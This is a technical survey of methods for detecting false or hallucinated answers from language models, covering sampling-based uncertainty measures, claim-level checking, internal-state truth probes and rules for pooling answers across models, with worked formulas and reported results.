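*Generating with Confidence* (2023) describes eccentricity, a measure that uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to give each answer a position in space. A wider spread around the centre means more uncertainty, and an answer far from the centre gets low confidence. According to the paper, raw degree and eccentricity scores are hard to interpret without calibration.

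Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the graph as a network along which heat can flow. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) builds the links from entailment in both directions and computes the Laplacian L. In the version that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes, the next step is the matrix K = exp(−tL), which represents how far heat spreads in time t. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues λₖ sum to 1, the score is

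−Σₖ λₖ ln λₖ.

When the answers are all closely linked, heat spreads evenly among them, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low. When they form separate groups, heat stays within each group, which produces several large eigenvalues and a higher entropy. Weak links between groups give an entropy in between, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" need not count as fully disagreeing.

These variants measure disagreement better, but they all give ten identical answers the lowest possible uncertainty, or close to it. Changing the question can reveal more. SPUQ, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues, alters the prompt and measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. For example, one could ask a model both whether 3.2 is greater than pi and whether pi is smaller than 3.2. An error that depends on one phrasing may then produce contradictory answers, but a misconception that persists across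 all the phrasings will not. If the new wording changes the question's meaning, the answers may differ for that reason instead.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person can agree on a birthplace and disagree on a career, so a single comparison of the full texts reveals little about either fact. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples several more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the main response against them. Its natural language inference (NLI) version compares the main response with the samples but doesn't compare the samples with each other. LUQ averages NLI scores over all pairs of responses to score the whole set.

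Decomposing an answer into claims allows a finer check. Each claim's score is the fraction of sampled responses that entail it. If four out of five sampled biographies say that a person was born in Osaka, that claim scores 0.8.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted semantic entropy to long answers. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and labelled 150 claims by hand, of which 45 were false. Regenerating a sentence did not work well, because the new sentence might describe someone's family where the old one described their job. So they had a model write six questions for each claim, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. For each question, they computed the entropy of the answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results across questions. This ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each was likely to be true, though the sample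 was small.

The prompt for those new answers included the biography written so far. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, warn that judging claims in their original context can make false ones look consistent. In their example, the model gets a person's profession wrong in a biography, then invents a career to fit. Several samples contain similar false stories, so their claims support one another. When the researchers ask about the profession in a separate session, the model's answers vary.

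In Fan and colleagues' Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, the model writes five long responses, splits them into claims and turns each claim into up to three questions. It then answers each question three times without seeing the original text. Finally, it estimates how much those answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. Faithfulness is one minus the average contradiction.

They tested six models on biographies of 50 people and on 50 other topics, most of them better known. Among the five models with published faithfulness scores, scores on the biographies ranged from 0.68 for Mistral Small 24B to 0.93 for GPT-4o. On the other topics, they ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. This fits the explanation that models invent more when they know less. But a question about an obscure person may also be ambiguous without its original context, and the same model wrote the questions, answered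 them and judged the contradictions. The scores therefore don't establish that a need for coherence caused every conflict between the text and the separate answers.

The full method combines the fraction of supporting responses with the faithfulness of the claim and those before it, giving nearby claims more weight. Its average AUROC on biographies was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for the fraction of supporting responses alone. Removing the influence of earlier claims lowered the AUROC by only 0.007 on the four models tested, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method. The method also used about 47% more tokens than a graph-based alternative. The published formula multiplies support by unfaithfulness and calls the product uncertainty, although more support should mean less uncertainty, so the code is worth checking before reproducing the method.

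### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that repeated sampling misses. They took each model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they counted it as a self-consistent error. A higher temperature would probably produce fewer such errors.

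They counted errors on trivia and science questions for nine model sizes, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 72B. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes. The models date from 2024, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in current models that reason at length.

The researchers then tested detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built separate test sets for the two kinds of error and paired each with the same number of correct answers. The ranges below cover all four models and both datasets.

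| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy's score drops sharply almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors that had no disagreement among repeated answers. The score can even fall below 0.5, because some true answers vary and so get less confidence than the false ones. The other two methods also got worse at distinguishing these errors from true answers, which is more informative because they don't compare repeated answers. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states lost accuracy too, though they did better than the methods in the table.

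Drawing more samples measures the model's distribution of answers more precisely, but doesn't show whether its most frequent answer is true. If a model gives the same false answer 99% of the time, all 15 samples will give that answer with probability 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. With 100 samples, there is a 63% chance of seeing at least one different answer. But if the other 1% goes to a single alternative, the entropy settles near 0.06 nats as the number of samples grows, and it would settle at the same value if the 99% answer were true.

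A second model may help detect errors that the first model repeats consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. That figure comes from one pair of models, and models with more similar training could share more errors. Tan and colleagues did not determine what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

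### Testing an answer in context

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, looked for evidence in the facts surrounding an answer. They started with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When the prompt showed other AI agents all giving the same wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The model's perfect agreement across samples had not indicated how easily it would change its answer.

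Their Neighbor-Consistency Belief score tests whether the model also knows related facts. If p* is the fraction of samples that answer the main question correctly, and pᵢ is the same fraction for neighbouring question i, the score for m neighbours is

NCB = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, and answers four neighbouring questions correctly in 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of samples. Agreement on the main question is 1, but NCB is 0.62. The 20% lowers NCB much more than it would lower an ordinary average, and if the model never answered one of the neighbouring questions correctly, NCB would be zero.

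In one example, a model was repeatedly asked about a railway that started in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine. It answered Belfast every time, but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When given a misleading passage that placed Burnham Junction in that county, the model changed its answer from Belfast to Burnham Junction.

The researchers built a dataset of 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring questions. They tested four models on the facts the models already answered with perfect consistency, ranked those facts by NCB, and compared the top and bottom 35%. The table shows how much accuracy fell when the models saw misleading contributions from other agents.

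| Model | Fall, low NCB | Fall, high NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Answers with well-known neighbours were more stable in all four models. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped, reducing the fall for low-NCB facts in Qwen3 30B from 28.8% to 16.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects and increased the fall for Qwen2.5 32B to 31.6%. The gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts persisted in larger models. The high-NCB facts were also more popular and easier, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity more than the structure of the model's knowledge.

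This work only partly addresses self-consistent errors. Its main tests include only facts that the models already answered correctly, and computing NCB requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbours. The results show which correct answers are fragile, but they don't help identify false answers that a model gives consistently. A practical detector would have to look for contradictions among the answers without knowing which were right. It might catch the Belfast error, but would miss a false belief if the model's related beliefs were also false and consistent with it.

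An answer that withstands misleading context can still be false. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B to keep its answers stable across contexts. On 100 newly taught facts, its average accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training method. The researchers warn that the same technique could make a false belief resistant to correction.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

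A model can give inconsistent confidence ratings even when its answers agree. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, imagine a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These ratings can't both be right, because they sum to more than 100%. They call this suggestibility, because seeing a claim makes the model more willing to accept it.

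Their method, DiNCo, has the model generate rival answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. If f(c₀) is the confidence in the original answer and f(cᵢ) the confidence in rival i, the corrected score is

f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ f(cᵢ)).

An NLI model sets the weights wᵢ so that duplicate rivals don't count twice and rivals compatible with the original answer get little weight. Suppose the language model gives a confidence of 0.6 to its original answer, 1980, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the rivals 1990 and 1985, which both have full weight. The total is 1.5, so the confidence in 1980 falls to 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. The maximum in the formula keeps the divisor from falling below 1, so the adjustment never raises the original confidence.

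The separate prompts are essential because a model that rates all the candidates together can make the numbers sum to 1 by arithmetic, which would hide the inconsistency. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3 8B rate ten candidate answers separately, its total confidence was higher on average for trivia questions it got wrong than for those it got right.

DiNCo then averages the corrected confidence with the fraction of sampled answers that agree with the original. If the corrected confidence is 0.4 and three of five sampled answers are 1980, matching the original, the final score is (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. The two parts can provide different information. Qwen3 8B's most likely answer was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

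On those trivia questions, DiNCo reached an AUROC of 0.879 with five samples and five rivals, compared with 0.785 for agreement among ten samples. Using 100 samples barely helped the simpler method. On SimpleQA, using only the text from GPT-4.1, DiNCo had a better ECE than agreement among samples, 0.161 against 0.220, but a much worse AUROC, 0.605 against 0.750. Someone who needs to rank GPT-4.1's answers without token probabilities would do better with simple agreement.

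DiNCo can correct a confident error if the model also assigns substantial confidence to the rival answers. If the model is highly confident in a misconception, it may assign little confidence to any rival. The total confidence across the answers then stays at or below 1, and DiNCo leaves the stated confidence unchanged.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, vary the model's caution instead of suggesting rival answers. The model answers the same question under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident. As *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) quotes it, the most cautious prompt tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". If μ is the mean of the five stated confidences, σ their standard deviation and a the fraction of prompts that produced the most common answer, the score is

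μ × a × 1 / (1 + σ/μ).

Suppose the model gives the same answer under four of five prompts and states confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The score is the product of the mean confidence (0.76), the agreement among answers (0.8) and the consistency of the confidences (0.84), which is 0.51. The score falls when the answer changes between prompts or when the confidence depends heavily on the prompt.

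Zhou and colleagues compared SteerConf with repeating one prompt five times and combining the answers. With GPT-3.5, SteerConf had an average AUROC of 0.754 across five datasets, against 0.730 for repetition and 0.564 for a single stated confidence. Repetition alone therefore gave most of the improvement in ranking. SteerConf's advantage over repetition was larger with Llama 3 70B, at 0.745 against 0.652.

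SteerConf's score cannot exceed the average stated confidence, which can make a well-calibrated model less calibrated. When Llama 3 70B reasoned through school mathematics problems, SteerConf raised its ECE from 0.050 to 0.078. If a model gives the same false answer at 100% confidence under all five prompts, the final score is also 1, because every factor in the formula is 1.

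## Can false answers be detected from a model's internal states?

When a model gives the same false answer every time, its text provides little evidence of the error, but the network's internal activity might still differ from the activity that produces a true answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers representing what the network has computed at that point. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

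A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The logistic version then turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. If w · h + b is 2, p is 0.88, and if it is −2, p is 0.12. To train the probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, save a hidden state for each, and adjust w and b to minimise a penalty of −log p for true statements and −log(1 − p) for false ones. The language model itself doesn't change. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, which researchers often call a truth direction.

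### SAPLMA

An influential early detector, SAPLMA, comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so that hydrogen's atomic number became 34.
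2. They fed each sentence to OPT 6.7B or Llama 2 7B and recorded the hidden state at the last word, trying five different layers.
3. They trained a small neural network on those hidden states to output the probability that a sentence is true. It has three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss.
4. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

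The classifier averaged 83% accuracy using the middle layer of Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. With OPT's best layer, it reached 71%. With sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, it reached 54%, so the wording alone was little help in detecting false statements.

The harder test used 245 sentences generated by OPT. Accuracy fell to 64% at the best layer, and SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only about half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%, which suggests that the scores ranked sentences better than they estimated probabilities. The best layer also moved from the 20th to the 28th, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain. GPT-4 labelled 84% of the same sentences correctly when prompted directly, without access to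 OPT's hidden states.

### LARS

Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, train a detector called LARS that needs token probabilities but no hidden states. It replaces fixed formulas such as length normalisation with a learned one. Fixed formulas miss some regularities. For example, Llama 2 7B gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, although it was about equally accurate on both. Fixed formulas can also miss the doubt signalled by "might" in an answer such as "might be Burj Khalifa", because every token can still have a high probability.

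LARS trains RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on labelled answers to output a score for a whole answer. The model's input is the question followed by the answer, with a vector after each answer token to represent that token's probability. To build the vector, the researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into k bins and the vector's positions into k equal blocks. If the probability falls in bin r, they set every position in the r-th block to one fixed value and the rest to 0.

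On trivia answers from Llama 2 7B, a version of LARS given only the text had an AUROC of 0.750, a version given only the probabilities had 0.721, and the full method had 0.851. The text-only result means that part of the score comes from learning which kinds of question and answer tend to be wrong, and this knowledge may not carry over to other subjects. On Llama 3 8B's answers to school mathematics problems, LARS had an AUROC of 0.684 when trained on trivia and search queries, compared with 0.836 when trained on mathematics. One of the fixed formulas scored 0.719 without training.

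### Looking for truth without labels

People can't always supply correct labels, and a probe may learn the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record both hidden states. They subtract the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a logistic probe to minimise

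[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities for the two versions. The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The second rules out the empty solution of giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. However, the CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", and the researchers scored whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

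A more basic problem is that properties other than truth can also make the loss zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can do this. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero.

The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many CCS probes learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead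 of the review's sentiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents a method meant to reduce the influence of such prominent features by normalising hidden states within clusters. This can remove a known distraction, but it can't guarantee that the most prominent remaining feature is truth.

### The Trilemma study

Supervised probes avoid this ambiguity only if their labels match something the model represents. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that most of these probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so every statement must be one or the other. The second is that human labels match what the model has stored. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for treating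 it as false. The third is that the final token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the claim is complete at "Latvia", and the signal may no longer be present at the full stop.

Three datasets built to test these assumptions include a third category, "neither", of statements about invented things. About half of the statements in each dataset contain "not".

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
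|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The sAwMIL probe starts with the hidden states of every token in a statement and one label for the whole statement. It finds the tokens that best separate one class, such as true statements, from the rest, keeps only those in the part that completes the claim, and trains a linear classifier on them. It does this for three classes (true, false and neither), and a formula combines the classifiers' outputs into a probability for each class. Conformal prediction then uses held-out statements to convert these probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as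 90% of the time. A set with more than one label indicates uncertainty.

The study compared sAwMIL with five alternatives on 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. Three alternatives were existing probes that separate only true from false statements. The simplest was the mean-difference probe, whose direction is the average hidden state of true statements minus that of false ones. The other two were a three-way linear classifier on the last token and direct questioning of the model with a multiple-choice prompt.

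The true-or-false probes did moderately well on new statements from their training dataset when they used only the last token. They did much worse when they scored every token, and they transferred poorly to the other two datasets. In some settings they did worse than the prompt, which also had problems. For example, Qwen 2.5 14B called too many statements false. The three-way classifier did much better than the true-or-false probes on the last token, but it also got worse when it scored every token. sAwMIL did well in both settings and transferred best.

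The comparison puts the older probes at a disadvantage. They never saw a "neither" statement in training and could choose that label only through an added conformal step, so they often confidently labelled statements about invented places true or false. This is a weakness in a detector, but it is different from failing to tell true statements from false ones. Part of sAwMIL's success may also come from recognising made-up names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge. Statements about real but obscure cities would be a better test of how probes handle missing knowledge.

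The directions for "true" and "false" were also not exact opposites, so they did not lie on one line. The third category may explain part of this, since both classifiers have to reject unfamiliar names and may share a component that does so.

### Where probes transfer

Probes did much better in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which studied long answers. Models wrote answers full of names, dates and citations, then Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each item as supported or not. The probe was trained on these labels to score each token as the model produces it. An item's score is the highest among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains small add-on weights inside the model. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

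| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with add-on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (new domain) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (new task) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probe performed no worse on medical answers and did well on mathematics, where there were no names or dates to check. An exception to the probe's advantage was mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, where semantic entropy scored slightly higher (0.852) than the linear probe (0.845). Probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on trivia as those trained on trivia, but probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers.

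A probe on one model could also check text written by another, and its performance usually dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04. An open model can therefore be used to check a closed one. The small drop also suggests that the probe relies mostly on information the reading model has about the text, rather than on a signal inside the writing model that the text is fabricated.

Results for smaller models are more modest. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) suspected that probes learn shortcuts such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Answer length then no longer helps, because a long answer is as likely to precede a right label as a wrong one. Across three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, probes trained only on trivia reached AUROCs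 of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. With Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.65 and 0.54 on the new datasets, while theirs fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and 0.65. The two probes also took their input from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that a model has some directions that track truth in many domains and others that work in only one, and that a probe picks up a mixture of both. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Training on all the domains together restored high performance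 on each, so the narrower training had missed a general direction. A developer who trains a probe this way still has to know which domains to include.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly, but their predictions were reversed when the statements contained "not". Probes on middle layers did not have this problem. Wording does not seem to explain the probes' success, at least on the datasets of simple statements that Marks and Tegmark used in 2023 to find truth directions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording alone and found that they performed close to chance on most of those datasets.

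### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a separate classifier can extract information about truth from a model's hidden states. It doesn't show that the model uses that information when it generates an answer, because the probe may rely on patterns that later layers don't use. To test whether the model does use it, researchers shift a hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes.

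Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the model's internal state along each direction just before the word that completes each statement, then compared the effects on the correct word and on a random word of the same length. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. This measure ignores the sign of the effect, so it shows that the direction influences the output but not that pushing along it makes the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one domain raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly lowered performance. The direction that detects falsehood across the most domains may therefore contribute little to producing true answers.

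*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a misconception learned in training could look much like a fact. This would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that probes, too, performed worse on self-consistent errors.

### Labels, access and new domains

The main drawback of a supervised probe is that it needs labelled data. LARS needed about 1,000 labelled questions to beat the fixed formulas. Labels for long answers can also be unreliable. A human agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 automated labels from Obeso and colleagues. In a separate test with planted errors, their labelling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

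Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, which outside users can't read in most commercial models. None of the probes described here was tested on a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well they would work on the strongest current systems.

A developer who moves a probe to a new domain needs some labelled answers from that domain, at least to check the ranking and reset the cut-off. Even in a familiar domain, a probe with a high AUROC can make many errors. In long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe caught 72% of unsupported items when its cut-off was set to wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to block doubtful answers to short factual questions, but blocking enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones. Their probes target invented items, so they can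 miss a sentence that describes a false connection between two real people.

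## When does pooling answers make them more accurate?

Probes need labelled data and access to a model's internals, but pooling can work without either. A system collects several answers to the same question, from one model or from many, and combines them by a rule. It never shows one model another's output. The combined answer can be more accurate than a typical single answer, but only if the answers have different errors.

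### The arithmetic of voting

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number n of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

If each of five voters is right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 voters, the majority is right 98.3% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time with five voters and only 15.4% with 25.

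Voters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the five 70% voters are independent on half the questions, but four copy the fifth on the other half. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to the average of 83.7% and 70%, or 76.8%. Even with unlimited voters, the majority would reach only 85%. Language models don't copy one another this way, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. These correlated errors are the main obstacle to pooling across models.

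Pooling repeated answers from one model has a different problem, because the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. For example, a model might give the right answer in 90% of samples on the easy 60% of yes-or-no questions, and in 40% of samples on the rest. A single answer is then right 70% of the time. A majority vote among five samples raises this to 72.2%, but a vote among 25 lowers it to 66.2%. With more samples, accuracy approaches 60%, because the vote settles on the wrong answer to every hard question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy also did not rise steadily with more samples. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a mix of easy and hard questions.

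When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives it in 30% of samples and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost always be right. But if the model still gives the right answer in 30% of samples and gives the same wrong answer in 40%, a large vote will almost always be wrong.

### Rules for combining answers

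Majority vote picks the answer a with the highest count,

Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where aᵢ is the i-th answer and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Confidence weighting counts each vote in proportion to its stated confidence cᵢ, so the total becomes Σᵢ cᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]. A more extreme rule simply takes the most confident answer.

If each of N models gives a probability pᵢ that a statement is true, the simplest rule is the mean, (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ. The log-odds mean averages on a different scale:

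σ((1/N) Σᵢ ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result back to a probability. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 have a mean of 0.75 and a log-odds mean of 0.80. According to Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, theorists recommend the log-odds mean for judges who are independent and well calibrated. It gives extreme probabilities more influence, so an overconfident model can do more damage.

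In 2017 Prelec and colleagues published a rule called "surprisingly popular". Each respondent answers the question and predicts what percentage of others will give each answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than predicted. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to say the same. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92. Only 80% actually say yes, so the rule picks no. The rule depends on an informed minority that anticipates the majority's mistake.

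Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to the probabilities of a single model. The score of a response r to a question q is

P(r | q) / P(r | "?"),

where the denominator is the probability of the response after a bare question mark. Asked which Dutch city is the seat of government, a model might give Amsterdam 0.5 and The Hague 0.4. If Amsterdam is ten times as likely as The Hague without the question, the ratio favours The Hague. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, but Goel tested only GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, which are now several generations old.

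The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates how reliable each source is without any known answers. It starts by treating the majority answers as true and measures how often each model agrees with them. It then recomputes the probability of each answer t as

P(t | a₁ … a_N) ∝ P(t) Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | t),

where πⱼ(a | t) is the estimated chance that model j answers a when the truth is t. The new probabilities give new reliability estimates, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends the method to open questions by using the models' answer probabilities and the similarity in meaning between answers. On three datasets it was better than earlier statistical and agentic methods at withholding false answers. The original method assumes that errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If most of the models share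 a misconception, it can give the one correct model a low reliability.

A learned rule gives each model a weight wᵢ, fitted on questions with known answers. One example is the logistic regression σ(b + Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ), where b is a constant.

The rules can give different answers for the same votes. Suppose two models say with 60% confidence that Philadelphia is the capital, and a third says with 90% confidence that it isn't. On average, the three predict that 90% of models will say yes.

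| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 against 1 | yes |
| Confidence weighting | 1.2 against 0.9 | yes |
| Highest confidence | 0.9 is the largest | no |
| Mean probability of yes | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.43 | no |
| Log-odds mean | 0.39 | no |
| Surprisingly popular | actual share 0.67, predicted 0.90 | no |
| Dawid-Skene, with estimated accuracies of 60%, 60% and 90% | probability of yes 0.20 | no |

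Five rules give the correct answer here because the confident dissenter is right, but they would overturn a correct majority on a question where the confident dissenter was wrong.

### Votes that did not help

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether any rule of this kind makes language models more truthful. They put two-option questions to five open-weight models and drew 25 answers from each at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. They also pooled the models' answers, giving 125 votes per question. They compared majority vote, highest confidence, confidence weighting, weighting by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. No rule was consistently better than a single answer. The summary of the conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, concludes that people should not treat agreement among AI systems as proof.

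The table shows the percentage of correct answers at temperature 1.0 on two of the four question sets, BoolQ (factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge).

| Model | BoolQ, single answer | BoolQ, majority | Exam, single answer | Exam, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
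| Qwen3 32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

The BoolQ results come from 100 questions, and the 95% interval for each majority extends about 8 to 10 points either way. These results rule out a large, general improvement, but not one of two or three points.

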